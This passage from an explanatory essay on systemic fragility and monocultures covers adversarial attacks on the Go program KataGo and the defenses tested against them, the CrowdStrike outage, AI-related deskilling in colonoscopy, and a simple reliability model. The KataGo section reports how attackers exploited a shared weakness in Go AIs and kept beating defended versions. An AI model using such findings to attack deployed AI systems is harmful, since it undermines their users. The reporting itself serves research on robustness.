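KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one updated version. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was now examining far more continuations per move.

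In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. The first was extra training on these positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds of training against steadily improving attackers. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer, a neural network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. KataGo at the time used convolutional networks, which built up their view of the board from small neighborhoods.

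| Defense | Win rate of an attacker trained against it | Continuations examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| More practice positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses made attacks harder to find but didn't stop them. Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness either, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from learning by self-play. If so, these programs resemble the corn hybrids, which differed in many ways but shared the feature that made them vulnerable.

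*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two types of network. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the estimated probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. That is encouraging, but the defenses that Tseng and colleagues tested also worked well against old attacks and then failed against new ones. KataGo's training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026. These networks play better, but that doesn't show that they resist the attack.

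Go meets only the first of the three conditions. The programs share a weakness, but someone has to carry out the attack separately in each game, and people can still judge the position for themselves. They may not trust their judgment, though. 羊城晚报 says that when an AI ignores one of its own unsettled groups, its opponent can be almost certain that the AI has an answer ready. That assumption is usually sensible, but it would have led people to overlook KataGo's mistake.

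### From software viruses to a faulty update

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security experts applied the comparison with farming to computers (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They warned that Microsoft's near-monopoly meant that a single attack could disrupt critical infrastructure, and concluded that "The goal must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). The digital rights group EDRi reports that they urged governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. Geer lost his job at the security company @stake, which said he had released the report without its approval.

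One critic, quoted in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, replied that any popular operating system attracts attackers. If alternatives to Windows became popular, people would write viruses for them too, as they had for the Macintosh in the early 1990s. This is a good argument that variety wouldn't reduce the number of attacks, but each attack would reach fewer computers because a virus written for one system usually can't infect another.

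On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines still canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures, because many of CrowdStrike's customers were large organizations that other people depend on. A product's market share can therefore be a poor guide to how much damage its failure would do.

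CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The fault spread quickly because the company had built its update system to protect all its customers against new threats within minutes. Macs and Linux computers were unaffected, but an airline that ran its check-in desks on Windows couldn't switch to them that morning. Some airline staff handwrote boarding passes.

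### Can people return to an abandoned method?

Records preserve many old strategies. Anyone can replay a Go opening from the 1600s, and a few rare openings returned after AlphaGo. But when an opponent departs from the recorded moves, a player needs judgment, which people may lose if they stop practicing.

Colonoscopy provides some evidence on how quickly this can happen. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a program in late 2021 and used it only on some days. In the three months before the program was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months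 after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations done without AI.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation and other changes over time could still explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautions against blaming AI alone.

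A later trial in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after giving it up, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI, but they did no better or worse after giving it up than before they started, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

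Both results could be right. The Norwegian trial ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mainly have missed small ones. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with AI than without it, so they had little reason to depend on it. But all the experienced doctors learned their skills before they had AI, so neither study can show how well doctors who trained with it from the beginning would perform without it.

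### The case for a common system

An easily overlooked drawback of variety is that somebody has to find and repair the faults in every system. Suppose each new system has one serious fault, which causes a failure on one day in 100 until it is repaired, independently of faults in other systems. Suppose also that every ten days of testing has an even chance of finding the fault. After 40 days of testing, a single system has a 1 in 16 chance of still having its fault. If users choose four systems and divide the 40 days equally, each system has a 1 in 2 chance of still having its fault.

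| | One system | Four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of users affected on a given day | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| Chance that everyone is affected on a given day | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1.6 billion |

The common system is eight times as reliable for the average user, but it is a million times as likely to fail everywhere at once. It is clearly better if failures do little harm and are easy to repair. If a total failure would kill people, the four systems may be worth their extra faults, though their advantage would be smaller if they had faults in common.

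The Go experiments support part of the case for standardization. Over nine rounds of training, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power to find attacks on a program as to defend it against them. Once KataGo's developers know about an attack, they can train a new network and offer it to every user. If players used ten unrelated programs, somebody would have to test and repair all ten.

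A common system can also include some variety. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft decided to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms. Scrambling can make a program's code differ between computers, so an attack that relies on a particular arrangement of the code may fail on most of them. Users still get the same features, and Microsoft has only one system to maintain. But scrambling doesn't help against a mistake in what the program is supposed to do, since every copy will make the same mistake.

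### What decides between one system and many

Testing is more reliable against accidents than against opponents. If a fault causes failures at random, years of trouble-free use are good evidence that the system is safe. But an opponent looks for situations that nobody has tried. People had used the Go program KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. Evolution can have a similar effect without a deliberate opponent, as when a strain of fungus spreads because it can infect the most common kind of corn.

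The case for a common system is also stronger when its managers can stop a failure before it spreads. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of its customers first and waited an hour, it could have spared nearly everyone else. The company later said it would release such updates in stages. When funds lost money together in August 2007, no one could stop them all from selling. Drug companies that all choose the wrong target fail more slowly, over years of research and trials, so some may learn from a competitor's failure in time to change course.

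Some failures are harder to notice than a crashed computer. If every hospital used a program that missed the same kind of growth, patients with that growth would receive reassuring results, and comparing hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem. A few hospitals with a different program, or doctors who worked without one, could provide a useful comparison even if they were less accurate on average.

Variety protects a group only when its members' failures add up to a larger loss. The loss of variety in Go openings creates almost no systemic fragility, because if every professional adopts a bad corner pattern, half of them still win their games and the profession loses little besides some quality of play. Farmers who all plant the same vulnerable corn, however, may all have a bad harvest at once, leaving nobody with a surplus to share.

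A small reserve can be enough if people can expand it quickly. Seed producers can grow a large supply from a limited stock of resistant plants within a few seasons, but a hospital needs years to train a doctor. Hospitals could try to maintain doctors' skills by turning AI off on some days, but the Polish centers were already doing that when detection fell. Such days may also harm patients, because some might leave with growths that AI would have caught. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by about 8 percentage points.
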